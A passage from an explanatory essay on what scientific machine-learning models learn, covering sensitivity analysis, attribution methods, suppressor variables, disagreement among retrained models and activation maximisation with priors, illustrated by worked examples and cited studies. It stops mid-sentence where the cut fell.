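# What scientific machine-learning models have learned: sensitivity analysis, activation maximisation and the search for new hypotheses

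## What it means to ask what a scientific model has learned

Scientists in many fields now train neural networks on data about molecules, weather, neurons, particle collisions and mathematical objects. A neural network is a computer program that computes outputs from inputs using a rule fitted to examples. Some scientists want only its predictions. Others hope that an accurate network has picked up a regularity that nobody has written down, and they analyse the finished network to find it. Methods for analysing a finished model are called post-hoc methods. Two basic ones are sensitivity analysis, which measures how much the output changes when an input changes slightly, and activation maximisation, which searches for the input that produces the strongest response in a chosen part of the network. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller,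 2017) is a tutorial on both techniques. Researchers had already used sensitivity analysis in medical diagnosis, in ecology and in predicting which chemicals cause mutations before it was written.

Both methods yield facts about a network. Whether they also yield facts about chemicals or ecosystems is a separate matter, and a harder one.

### Functions, units and gradients

*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) defines a model as any fixed function $f_\theta(x)$ that turns a measurement $x$ into a prediction, with its parameters $\theta$ set by earlier measurements. Newton's law of gravity is a model in this sense, with one parameter, the gravitational constant, and so is a neural network with thousands or millions of parameters. "Learning" means only that training adjusts the parameters step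 by step until the outputs lie close to the known answers for a set of examples.

The function is a chain of small steps. A unit, or neuron, takes numbers from the layer before it, forms a weighted sum and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear rule. A unit with two inputs might compute

$$h = \max(0,\; 2x_1 - x_2).$$

The inputs (3, 1) give 5. The network's representation of an input consists of the numbers that its internal units compute for that input.

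The gradient of a function at a point is the list of its slopes there, one for each input, and it can differ from point to point. At (3, 1) the gradient of $h$ is (2, −1), so a small rise in $x_1$ raises the result by twice that rise, and a small rise in $x_2$ lowers the result by an amount equal to the rise. At (0, 1) the weighted sum is negative, so the unit returns zero. Small changes to the inputs don't alter that result, so the gradient is (0, 0).

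### Local and global questions

A local question, such as why the network labelled a particular mole a melanoma, concerns one input. Sensitivity analysis, which works at one data point, suits this kind of question. A global question, such as what a unit responds to in general, concerns the network or one of its units across all inputs, and activation maximisation is better suited to it. For the small unit above, the local answer at (3, 1) is the pair of slopes, while the global answer is that the unit responds whenever $2x_1$ exceeds $x_2$, and more strongly the wider the gap.

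Global answers can easily be too simple. Montavon and colleagues point out that the inputs for a concept may form several separate clusters or one elongated region, in which case no single prototype (the input that activation maximisation returns) represents them all. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, reproduce an example from earlier work on image networks, in which a single unit responds to bees, car bodies and the heads of cats. An analyst can keep the prototype near a chosen data point by penalising distance from it, but as the penalty grows, the prototype turns into that data point and carries no information. Montavon and colleagues suggest that it then makes more sense to ask which features of that particular input matter. They give the example of biomedical data, which are best examined for a given stage of a disease,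 or a given patient or organ.

Either kind of answer must be in a form that people can understand. Montavon and colleagues define an interpretation as the mapping of an abstract concept, such as a predicted class, into a domain that humans can make sense of. Images and text qualify because people can view or read them. The definition excludes abstract vector spaces, such as word embeddings (the long lists of numbers that represent words in language software), and undocumented input features.

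Scientific data don't fit this definition neatly. A doctor can inspect a photograph of a skin lesion. In a table of particle momenta, every column has a known meaning, but nobody can see an energy by looking along a row, because energy depends on several entries together. If a network's internal numbers encode such a quantity, they form an abstract representation, meaning that no single typical input shows what they represent. Images can also be difficult because, as Freiesleben and colleagues note, scientists seldom have questions about pixels. They ask about objects, which somebody must first translate into pixels.

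### The model, the data and the world

"The network has found that X matters" can mean that the model uses X, that the data contain a pattern involving X, or that X is part of how the world works. People switch between these meanings without noticing.

An analysis might find that a network trained to distinguish photographs of dogs from photographs of wolves relies on snow in the background. This would be true of the model, and it would reflect a real pattern in the data: most of the wolves were photographed in snow and most of the dogs were not, so the network learned to use snow to tell them apart. But snow doesn't make an animal a wolf, and a wolf on grass is still a wolf. The analysis is correct as a description of the model and its data, and becomes wrong only if someone reads it as a description of the animals.

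Running the usual checks more carefully would not catch this. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, distinguish two checks that researchers run. Reliability checks test whether the model's predictions match what happens, and faithfulness checks test whether the explanation matches the model. The wolf network could pass both if the test photographs came from the same collection, because neither tests whether the model works the way the phenomenon does.

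Conversely, a model can miss a law its data obey. Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on planetary orbits until it predicted trajectories accurately. They then trained it further on a small set of examples giving the force on the planet at each point. They reasoned that a network already organised around Newton's mechanics should extend these examples correctly, but theirs did not. When they fitted a formula to the forces it predicted, they got a nonsensical law of gravity. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up investigating the cause, notes that the failure persists in a network the size of the language model GPT-2 trained on up to 20 billion tokens (units of training data).

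Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) conclude in *From Observation to Insight* that interpretability research interprets the model, not the world. In their example from biology, analysts examined networks trained on gene activity in single cells and found internal circuits that reflected which genes are active together, but not which genes regulate which others.

### What connects a model to its target

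*Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (Sullivan, 2022) uses the term "link uncertainty" for a lack of scientific and empirical evidence connecting a model to its target phenomenon. Its first example is the economist Thomas Schelling's checkerboard model of segregation. Schelling put two kinds of coin on a checkerboard and moved any coin with more than 70% of its neighbours of the other kind to the nearest free square, repeating this until no coin needed to move. The board ended up segregated. Anyone can understand the rule completely, but the model showed only how segregation could arise from mild preferences about neighbours. Whether such preferences drive segregation in real cities was an empirical question, and the first tests, many years later, gave limited support.

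Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque. The first distinguishes melanoma from harmless moles in photographs. Extensive medical evidence already connects a mole's appearance with cancer, so the link is strong. The second, the "deep patient" model, predicts a wide range of diseases from medical records, but it performed poorly on uncomplicated diabetes, which should have been easy. Its builders guessed that because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, having had the test did not distinguish one patient from another. If so, for other diseases the model partly tracks doctors' decisions to order a test, which reflect a suspicion of illness rather than its cause. The third predicts sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. Shown one gay and one straight person, it told them apart correctly 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. Its builders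 presented it as support for a theory about hormones before birth, although they acknowledged that many of the features it tracks are cultural, such as grooming and the conventions of profile pictures.

The three cases are equally opaque but people gain different degrees of understanding from them, so Sullivan concludes that understanding is limited by the evidence for the link between a model and the phenomenon. The argument seems right that opacity alone does not determine how much people can understand. It is less clear how much the networks contribute, because in the melanoma case most of the understanding already existed in dermatology.

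Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, makes the related objection that Sullivan overstates the role of such models in explanation. Jensen argues that a network identifies variables that carry information about others, but people don't know the causal mechanism connecting them. She calls this mechanism uncertainty, and would class the networks as phenomenological models, which rest on data and leave the mechanism open. Sullivan, in *Do ML models represent their targets?*, prefers to treat them as highly idealised toy models. The choice affects what a scientist does next. A scientist facing link uncertainty needs evidence that the model's dependencies hold in the target at all, whereas one facing mechanism uncertainty accepts the dependencies and investigates what produces them.

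### Which questions a fitted model can answer

Freiesleben and colleagues ask which statements about the world an analyst may infer from a neural network. In their example, an invented researcher, Laura, uses real data on Portuguese pupils to study how language skills are related to mathematical skills. She first fits a straight line. A pupil with an average grade in Portuguese has an expected mathematics grade of 10.46 out of 20, and each further point in Portuguese is associated with an increase of 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 0.91). Both numbers represent something about the pupils. She then trains a three-layer network on all the recorded attributes, which predicts better, reducing the mean squared error on unseen pupils from 16.0 to 8.9. However, only the network's function as a whole represents anything about the pupils, not its individual weights.

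What the whole function stands for follows from the training. A network that minimises squared error approximates the conditional expectation

$$m(x) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X = x],$$

which here is the average mathematics grade $Y$ among pupils with attributes $x$. A network can help to answer a question about the world only if someone could compute the answer from the ideal function $m$, together with knowledge of how the attributes are distributed. Laura's question passes. She wants the average mathematics grade given the Portuguese grade $X_p$ alone, and she gets it by averaging the network's output over the other attributes as they occur among pupils with that grade:

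$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_p] = \mathbb{E}[\,m(X) \mid X_p\,].$$

The recipe has five steps: formalise the question, check that the ideal function could answer it, design the calculation, estimate the result from the available data, and quantify the error. Laura's error bands are narrow for Portuguese grades between 8 and 17. She has data on few pupils outside that range, so the true value there may lie far from her curve.

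An analyst can learn about the world from a network only if it fits well and the analyst evaluates it on realistic inputs, because its output for a combination of attributes that never occurs describes nothing in the world. An engineer looking for faults may want such unrealistic inputs. Freiesleben and colleagues call that model audit, and they blame much of the confusion in the field on mixing it up with scientific inference. The analyst also learns only about associations. Laura learns that pupils who do well in Portuguese tend to do well in mathematics, but she would need an experiment or further assumptions about causes to learn whether tutoring in Portuguese would raise anyone's mathematics grade.

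Sensitivity analysis measures a slope at one pupil, and that slope describes the world only if pupils with slightly different attributes exist. Of the questions Freiesleben and colleagues list, activation maximisation comes closest to the question of under which realistic conditions a given outcome occurs. In 2022 they wrote "no method yet" beside the general version of that question.

### Structure, content and discovery

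Physicists often use "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably, but Gambhir and colleagues distinguish them. Interpretability concerns a model's structure, and whether people can understand, at least approximately, how it gets from input to output. Explainability concerns its scientific content, and whether people can connect what they found in the structure with existing knowledge of the field. On these definitions, a map of gradients over an image belongs to interpretability, because it shows what the model is sensitive to without establishing causal importance. Montavon and colleagues call such a map an explanation, so readers need to check which definitions a paper uses. Formulas that people wrote by hand can also be interpretable without being explainable. For example, astrophysicists describe the density of dark matter halos with simple empirical curves. They know what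 each parameter does to the curve but cannot say why it has that shape.

Gambhir and colleagues hold that a discovery needs a high degree of both interpretability and explainability. Nobody can check the claim without interpretability, and without explainability it is a list of numbers that nobody could recognise as new.

Comparing a model's results with existing knowledge has its own danger, though, because people are good at making results fit. Suppose a formula-finding program returns Newton's gravitational potential plus a small extra term in $1/r^3$, which general relativity predicts. A physicist who knew only Newton's theory might blame the program's settings, trust the model less, or decide that the theory is incomplete. Gambhir and colleagues advise deciding in advance which surprises will count as faults and which as findings. They say that in high-energy physics, physicists have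 learned a good deal with the help of machine learning, but explaining a model has "not yet" revealed anything novel.

### What would count as a hypothesis

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, borrow from neuroscience, where researchers met the same problem decades earlier. One of their principles separates the information a network represents from the information it uses. An analyst can often recover a quantity from a network's internal numbers even though the output does not depend on it. Similarly, experimenters can decode the category of an object a person sees from activity across broad parts of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will categorise the object. To establish that a network uses a piece of information, researchers remove or alter it and see whether later computations change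 as expected.

Even a successful test of that kind supports only a claim about the model. The network may reach its answers through a different process from the one that generated the data, so Hu and colleagues at first treat a mechanism found inside it as a source of hypotheses.

To be such a source, a model has to yield a claim that people can state. "This unit is active" is not yet a claim about animals or cells, and neither is a synthetic image that no one can describe. The claim must also be new to scientists. Posner and colleagues report that analyses of protein models have recovered binding sites and structural motifs. Biologists already knew about both, so these findings are good evidence that the method works but add nothing to biology.

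Someone must also be able to test the claim without the model. Hu and colleagues ask for tests that are independent of the interpretability analysis and, where possible, of the model itself, such as new datasets, interventions or direct measurements. Sullivan suggests testing the correlations in the deep patient model with further statistical models, clinical trials and long-term studies of patients. By Hu and colleagues' standard, the trials and long-term studies are stronger tests, because another model fitted to the same records would also reflect the doctors' testing habits.

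## How sensitivity analysis works and what it measures

Sensitivity analysis turns a network's gradient into one score for each input. In the common version, which Montavon and colleagues set out, the score of input $i$ at a data point $x$ is the squared slope:

$$R_i(x) = \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^2.$$

Squaring the slope removes its sign, so a high score means that a small change in the input would change the output a lot, either up or down. The scores also depend on units. If someone records a length in millimetres instead of metres, its slope becomes a thousand times smaller and its score a million times smaller, though the model behaves as before. Analysts therefore usually rescale the inputs to a comparable spread before ranking them.

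### Computing the slopes

A network may have thousands of inputs, and changing each one in turn would take thousands of runs. Backpropagation, which training already uses to adjust a network's weights, computes all the slopes in a single backward pass. By the chain rule of calculus, the slope along one path through the network is the product of the slopes of its steps, and the slope for an input is the sum of the slopes along all paths from that input to the output.

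The unit from the previous section, $h_1 = \max(0,\, 2x_1 - x_2)$, can serve as part of a small network. Add a second unit $h_2 = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2)$ and an output $f = 3h_1 + 2h_2$. At the point (3, 1) the units compute 5 and 4, and the output is 23. Going backwards, the output rises by 3 for each unit of $h_1$ and by 2 for each unit of $h_2$. Multiplying by the slopes inside the units and adding the two paths gives

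$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1} = 3\cdot 2 + 2\cdot 1 = 8, \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_2} = 3\cdot(-1) + 2\cdot 1 = -1.$$

The scores are 64 and 1. The low score of $x_2$ comes partly from cancellation, since it lowers one unit and raises the other.

The scores add up to 65, which is the squared length of the gradient:

$$\sum_i R_i(x) = \|\nabla f(x)\|^2.$$

The length of the gradient is the fastest rate at which the output can rise. If both inputs move a short distance in the steepest direction, $x_1$ supplies 64/65 of the rise and $x_2$ supplies 1/65. The scores therefore divide up a change in the output rather than its value. Adding 100 to $f$ would raise the output to 123 but leave both scores unchanged. Montavon and colleagues give the example of a network that detects cars, where the scores show what would make an image more or less of a car, not what makes it a car.

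### Scores for the value of the output

Several other attribution methods try to explain the value of the output. The simplest multiplies each slope by the input itself, $\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\, x_i$. In the small network this gives 8 · 3 = 24 and −1 · 1 = −1, which add up to the output of 23. The sum is exact because scaling all the inputs by a positive number scales the output by the same number. This holds for networks built from such units without constant terms, but not for functions in general.

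The product $f = x_1x_2$ at the point (3, 0.1) shows how far sensitivity analysis and gradient times input can differ. The gradient is 0.1 for $x_1$ and 3 for $x_2$. Sensitivity analysis squares these values to get 0.01 and 9, so $x_2$ scores nine hundred times higher. This makes sense because a small change in $x_2$ has thirty times the effect of an equal change in $x_1$. Gradient times input gives each variable 0.3, which also makes sense because setting either one to zero would remove the whole product. But these two scores add up to 0.6, twice the value of the function, because doubling both inputs quadruples a product.

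Integrated gradients repairs the sum. The analyst picks a baseline $x'$, often an input of all zeros, and averages the slope along the straight line from the baseline to the data point:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha.$$

Adding up slopes along a path recovers the total change along it, so the scores always sum to $f(x) - f(x')$. For the product, with a baseline of (0, 0), each factor gets a score of 0.15, and the two scores sum to the correct 0.3.

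Integrated gradients also handles saturation, where the output has levelled off. For example, $f = \min(x, 1)$ is flat at $x = 2$, so the gradient and gradient times input are both zero, even though the output is 1 only because $x$ is well above zero. Along the path from a baseline of 0 to 2, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so integrated gradients gives 2 · ½ = 1. With a baseline of 1.5 the score would be zero, because the output does not change between 1.5 and 2. Since the score depends on the baseline, published scores are incomplete unless they name it.

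Sensitivity can also be measured without calculus, by changing an input by a definite amount (a finite perturbation) and running the network again. At $x = 2$ in the same example, reducing the input by 0.5 leaves the output unchanged, while reducing it by 1.5 lowers the output to 0.5. Miao and Matveev (2025), in *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models*, applied this method to VGG-16, an image network with five blocks of layers, trained on small colour photographs. They changed one pixel in one colour channel and measured how the size of each block's output changed. The resulting maps for red, green and blue differed considerably in the first block but looked much alike in the fourth, which suggests that the later layers respond less to colour. However, Miao and Matveev could not draw many firm conclusions from the maps.

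### Sobol indices and the whole range of inputs

Each of these scores is calculated for a single data point. In engineering and environmental modelling, "sensitivity analysis" also covers global methods, which vary all the inputs together over their ranges. Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues argue in *Position Paper* (2023) that interpreting machine-learning models is a branch of this older field, and that machine-learning researchers have redeveloped some of its methods without crediting it. The best-known global measures, the Sobol indices, date from 1990 and build on a decomposition that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1948.

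The idea is to split the variance of the output, $V(y)$, into parts due to single inputs, to pairs of inputs and so on. The first-order index is the share due to one input alone, and the total index adds every interaction in which that input takes part:

$$S_i = \frac{V_i}{V(y)}, \qquad S_{Ti} = 1 - \frac{V_{\sim i}}{V(y)}.$$

Here $V_i$ is the variance that input $i$ explains by itself, and $V_{\sim i}$ is the variance that all the other inputs explain together. Suppose two fair coins each give +1 or −1 and the output is their product. Seeing only one coin doesn't help predict the output, so both first-order indices are 0. But predicting the output requires both coins, so both total indices are 1.

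Miao and Matveev computed the indices for a small network that predicts diabetes from eight clinical measurements. They trained it on 500 patients, and it classified 82.5% of 200 others correctly. With 65,536 sample points, the first-order indices were highest for glucose, body mass index and age. As a check, they retrained the network on those three measurements plus insulin, and accuracy stayed at about 80%. With only the other four measurements, it fell to about 69%. This test is useful because it compares the ranking with what happens when measurements are actually removed.

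The standard calculation draws the inputs independently, so it includes combinations that no patient has. It also becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. The photographs in the VGG-16 experiment have 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 inputs, so Miao and Matveev used local methods instead.

### Tests against the model's own behaviour

Researchers often draw the scores for an image as a saliency map, which marks the high-scoring pixels. These maps can look convincing even when they don't reflect what the network learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested for this by replacing the trained weights of image networks with random numbers and computing the maps again. A map that hardly changes fails the test, because it cannot be showing anything the network learned. Some popular methods failed, although the plain gradient passed.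 A method that passes can still mislead people about what the model does, since the test only checks whether its maps depend on the weights.

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) set a harder test, which is whether a user can tell from an attribution how the model will respond when one feature changes near a given example. They studied methods that are both complete and linear. In a complete method, the scores sum to the difference between the output and its average over the baseline. In a linear method, a feature that does not interact with others gets the score it would get alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. SHAP is a widely used method that averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features.

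One-input functions show the difficulty. At $x = 2$ with a baseline of 0, a complete method must give the single input a score of $f(2) - f(0)$. Each of these functions gets a score of exactly 1:

| Function | Score at $x = 2$ from baseline 0 | Slope at $x = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $\min(x, 1)$ | 1 | 0 |
| $x/2$ | 1 | 0.5 |
| $\min(x,\, 3 - x)$ | 1 | −1 |

Someone who knows only the score can't tell whether raising $x$ would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the same is true of networks with many inputs. For any behaviour near the example and any score, they construct a model that has both, by keeping the function fixed near the example and changing it further away, where the baseline lies. No rule for reading the scores can therefore guarantee a true positive rate above its false positive rate, so none is guaranteed to do better than a coin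 toss. The proof requires a baseline that extends beyond the neighbourhood of the example and a class of models rich enough to contain the altered functions. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second condition.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and attributions might be more reliable on a trained network. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. For each dataset they trained ten networks and took 20 test examples. They moved one feature at a time up or down by as much as 10% of its range and recorded the change in output. Then they checked whether the attributions predicted which way the output would move and whether the feature mattered much at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. The plain gradient and two other local methods did much better on some of the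 tabular tasks, but on images every method was close to chance.

The gradient, the simplest method, is therefore the best one for the narrow question it was designed to answer. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it always shows whether an output responds to a feature, for small enough changes. For larger changes, they recommend running the model many times. In their example, if the output can't change faster than the inputs do, about 20,000 runs are enough to check ten features for a 1% change in the output, with no false alarms and over 90% of real effects found. An analyst with access to the model can often run it that many times.

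### Inputs that help without being informative

A score can be right about the model and still mislead a scientist about the data. Suppose an instrument records a signal $z$, which is +1 or −1, together with some noise $\eta$, while a second instrument picks up only the noise:

$$x_1 = z + \eta, \qquad x_2 = \eta.$$

The best predictor of the signal $z$ is $f = x_1 - x_2$, which removes the noise and recovers $z$ exactly. Its slopes are 1 and −1, so both squared gradients are 1. Yet $x_2$ by itself contains no information about the signal. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable.

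Switching to a method that divides the output's value among the inputs doesn't help. If the signal is 1 and the noise is 5, the inputs are 6 and 5. Gradient times input and integrated gradients from a zero baseline then both give scores of 6 and −5. A reader would conclude that the second instrument's reading was strong evidence against a positive signal, when it contained only noise.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, work out a more general case, in which the noise in the two inputs has standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$. The best linear classifier then gives the inputs weights in the ratio

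$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\,c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}.$$

With the variances they use in their plots, 0.8 and 0.5, a correlation of 0.8 is enough to give the suppressor slightly more weight than the informative input. They derive similar results for methods that measure how much worse the predictions become when someone removes an input or shuffles its values. These methods also give the suppressor a score above zero, because the model predicts less well without it.

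Suppressors can be ordinary variables. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model corrects the reading for age. An attribution method will then mark age as important, and a researcher may look for a reason why the disease affects older people. The paper proposes a minimum requirement called the statistical association property. Under this requirement, a method may mark a feature as important only if the feature, taken alone, is statistically associated with the target. The paper lists methods that violate it, including the gradient, integrated gradients, SHAP and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one data point. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), a benchmark on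 artificial data, had already found that many popular methods do poorly when suppressors are present.

The problem is that the partial derivative for $x_2$ describes what happens when $x_2$ rises while $x_1$ stays fixed. In practice, more noise raises both readings together, and the output doesn't change. An analyst needs the data as well as the model to see this. For linear models, one remedy is to replace each weight with the covariance between the input and the model's output, which in the example gives 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) addresses the harder problem of nonlinear models.

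However, a scientist who applied the proposed requirement strictly to single features would miss pure interactions between them. In the game with two coins, neither coin alone is associated with the product, so a method that met the requirement would have to give both a score of zero, although together they determine the product completely. Haufe and colleagues themselves mention diseases that depend on complex interactions between genes as something scientists hope to discover in this way. The requirement seems more useful as a warning. If a feature has a high score but no association with the target, the next step is to find out whether it cancels noise or works in combination with another feature.

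### When equally good models disagree

Correlated inputs cause another problem, even when all of them are informative. If two measurements are nearly identical, one network may rely on the first and another, trained in the same way from a different random start, on the second. Both predict equally well. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A ranking that is faithful to each network has to change when the network does. A stable ranking is wrong about at least one of them, and a ranking that leaves the two features unranked is incomplete. A proof assistant, a program that checks each logical step, has verified the proof. The theorem does not establish how often real models disagree this much, which has to be measured.

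Zhu, Miao and colleagues measured this on scientific data in the preprint *Towards Understanding Sensitive and Decisive Patterns in Explainable AI* (2024), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 as *Towards unveiling sensitive and decisive patterns in explainable AI*. The figures here come from the preprint. The study covers geometric deep learning, which uses networks designed for points in space, such as the atoms of a molecule or the hits in a particle detector. It distinguishes sensitive patterns, the points that most influence a given model's prediction, from decisive patterns, the points that determine the right answer regardless of the model. In one data set, the task is to detect the decay of a tau particle into three muons, and the decisive points are the hits that the muons leave.

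Zhu and colleagues compared 13 methods on three network designs and four data sets: two from particle physics, one on molecules and one on the binding of drugs to proteins. Eight methods were post-hoc, and the other five built an interpretable part into the network and trained the two together. Every combination used ten random starts, although two slow methods ran on only two of the data sets. To score a method on sensitive patterns, they removed the points it had selected, or kept only those points, and checked the effect on the predictions. For decisive patterns, they compared the method's scores with labels that the networks never saw in training. On three of the data sets, the score for decisive patterns runs from 50 for random ranking to 100 for perfect ranking.

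A method could do well at finding sensitive patterns and poorly at finding decisive ones. GradCAM, which applies gradients to the network's internal numbers, scored 93.6 for sensitive patterns on one design in the particle-tracking data but only 69.4 for decisive ones. LRI-Gaussian, a built-in method that learns how much random noise can be added to each point's position without harming the prediction, scored 92.9 for decisive patterns in the same setting. Methods with a built-in interpretable part scored highest for decisive patterns in ten of the twelve combinations of data and design. This does not show that such methods are better in general, since two of the other built-in methods often did badly.

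The gap could have come from poor attribution methods, so Zhu and colleagues bypassed them. They took 50 trained models for each design, selected the decisive points by hand from the labels, and measured how much the models depended on those points. The dependence was generally low, even though some models were up to 98% accurate, and it varied widely between random starts. This is the study's strongest evidence because it shows that even a perfect description of these models would have described the task poorly.

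### Averaging over models and checking known answers

Defenders of post-hoc methods can reply that scientists could average a method's scores over several retrained networks, which should remove the disagreement between them if it is largely accidental. Zhu and colleagues tried this with ten networks, giving more weight to networks where the method had done better at finding sensitive patterns. The weighting doesn't require knowing the right answers, so a scientist could use it on a new problem. The match with decisive patterns improved on average by 13% on the molecules, 9% and 7% on the two particle data sets and 8% on the proteins. Averaging several runs of a method on one network worked much less well, so the benefit came from retraining.

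The gain was uneven, as the results for one of the three designs show:

| Method | Molecules, single network | Molecules, ten networks | Particle tracks, single network | Particle tracks, ten networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 76.0 | 82.4 | 68.7 | 69.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 78.6 | 91.9 | 68.8 | 69.7 |
| GradCAM | 57.8 | 63.4 | 69.4 | 75.1 |

On the molecules, integrated gradients came within about five points of LRI-Gaussian, which scored 97.1, but on the particle tracks it hardly improved. Its scores there had varied little between random starts, so it had probably picked the same wrong points in all ten networks, and averaging cannot correct an error that every network shares. Suppressors cause errors of this kind. In the example with two instruments, every well-trained network will approximate $x_1 - x_2$, so averaging any number of them will still give the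 two inputs equal scores.

Zhu and colleagues also trained 150 networks of varying quality for each design and found that the post-hoc scores matched the decisive patterns more closely as accuracy rose. They conclude that searching for decisive patterns may be futile where no model predicts well.

Defenders also reply that a method should be tested on problems with known answers before it is used on one without. Haufe and colleagues want this too, and climate scientists have built their own benchmarks for it. Such a test can rule a method out, but a good result is weaker evidence in the method's favour, because performance on one problem may not carry over to the next. Averaged integrated gradients, for example, performed excellently on the molecules but was mediocre on the tracks. A benchmark is therefore most informative when its inputs are correlated in much the same way as the scientist's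 own data. The same caution applies to gradient scores like those mathematicians have used on knots, although the mathematicians could look for a proof.

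## How activation maximisation works and what it shows

Sensitivity analysis computes a gradient once, at an input the analyst already has. Activation maximisation follows the gradient for many steps to build a new input. Training also follows gradients, but activation maximisation changes the input instead of the weights.

### The search

The analyst first picks a unit, which may be an output, such as the score for melanoma, or a number deep inside the network. The search usually starts from random noise, though it can start from a real input. The analyst computes the gradient of the unit's response $f(x)$ with respect to the input, moves the input a small step in that direction, and repeats:

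$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}.$$

The number $\eta$ sets the step size. The search ends after a fixed number of steps or when the response stops rising. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) notes that the problem is generally non-convex, so the response can have many peaks. The search climbs to a peak near its starting point, and a higher one may exist elsewhere.

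The search can fail in two ways on the unit from the first section, $h = \max(0,\, 2x_1 - x_2)$. At (1, 0), the unit returns 2 and its gradient is (2, −1). A step size of 0.1 moves the input to (1.2, −0.1), where the unit returns 2.5. Every further step adds another 0.5, so the search never ends. At (0, 1), the gradient is zero, so a search that starts there stays there. Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so a search over images does stop, but Miao and Matveev warn that the result may be full of extreme pixels and fine repeating patterns, because nothing in the procedure favours real images.

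The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty that grows with the size of the input. If the analyst maximises $2x_1 - x_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1^2 + x_2^2)$ instead, the gradient becomes $(2 - x_1,\; -1 - x_2)$, and the search settles at (2, −1), where the gradient is zero.

### Three kinds of prior

A penalty of this kind is a simple prior, a term that keeps the search close to realistic inputs. Montavon and colleagues set out three versions for a network that gives the probability $p(c \mid x)$ of a class $c$. The first uses the squared length of the input, often called an L2 penalty:

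$$\max_x \; \log p(c \mid x) - \lambda \|x\|^2.$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. For photographs, the resulting prototypes are mostly grey, with a few edges and patches of colour in strategic places. The network responds strongly to these prototypes, but many look unnatural.

The second version replaces the penalty with a density model $p(x)$, a separate model trained to estimate how probable each input is:

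$$\max_x \; \log p(c \mid x) + \log p(x).$$

By Bayes' rule, this sum equals $\log p(x \mid c)$ plus a constant, so the prototype is the most probable input for the class if both models are accurate.

Good density models are hard to train for complex data, so the third version uses a generator, a network $g$ that turns a list of random numbers $z$, called a code, into a realistic input. The search changes the code and leaves the generator to produce the input:

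$$\max_z \; \log p(c \mid g(z)) - \lambda \|z\|^2, \qquad x^* = g(z^*).$$

The penalty now favours codes that the generator would often draw at random. Montavon and colleagues caution that a probable code does not always produce a probable input.

They compared the three versions on a small network that reads handwritten digits. The network classified every prototype with full certainty, but only the density model and the generator produced sharp, realistic digits. A network's confidence therefore doesn't indicate whether an input is realistic. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) describes an extreme case from earlier work, in which networks classified images resembling white noise as familiar objects with 99.99% confidence.

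A stronger prior prevents such results, but it can also hide faults in the network. Suppose the network that tells wolves from dogs responds only to snow. With a weak prior, the search might return a white texture with no animal in it, and the analyst would see the problem. A generator trained on photographs of wolves and dogs would more likely return a wolf standing in snow. The picture would look like evidence that the network recognises wolves, although the wolf came entirely from the generator. As the prior is given more weight, the search comes closer to maximising $p(x)$ alone, and the network under study has less effect on the result.

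Montavon and colleagues therefore suggest choosing the prior by purpose. For finding faults in the network, a prior that merely favours natural colours can be enough. For learning about a concept the network predicts correctly, a weak prior is riskier than a strong one, because it allows prototypes far from any real data. Scientists usually want to learn about a concept, but they can't be sure beforehand that the network predicts it correctly, so it seems sensible to run the search with both a weak and a strong prior and compare the results.

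### What the prior adds in a linear model

For a linear model, the effect of the prior can be worked out exactly. Let the response be $w \cdot x$, where $w$ is the list of weights. With the simple penalty, the search maximises

$$w \cdot x - \tfrac{1}{2}\|x\|^2.$$

The gradient is $w - x$, so the prototype is $x^* = w$, a plain copy of the weights. Now suppose the prior is a Gaussian density centred on zero with the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the data. Its logarithm is $-\tfrac{1}{2}x^\top \Sigma^{-1} x$ plus a constant, and the gradient of the new objective is $w - \Sigma^{-1}x$. Setting it to zero gives

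$$x^* = \Sigma w.$$

Suppose a model has two inputs with variance 1 and correlation 0.9, but uses only the first, so that $w = (1, 0)$. The prototype is (1, 0.9). The second value is almost as large as the first, although the model ignores the second input, because under the prior a high value of the first input usually comes with a high value of the second.

Models that work quite differently can then yield nearly the same prototype:

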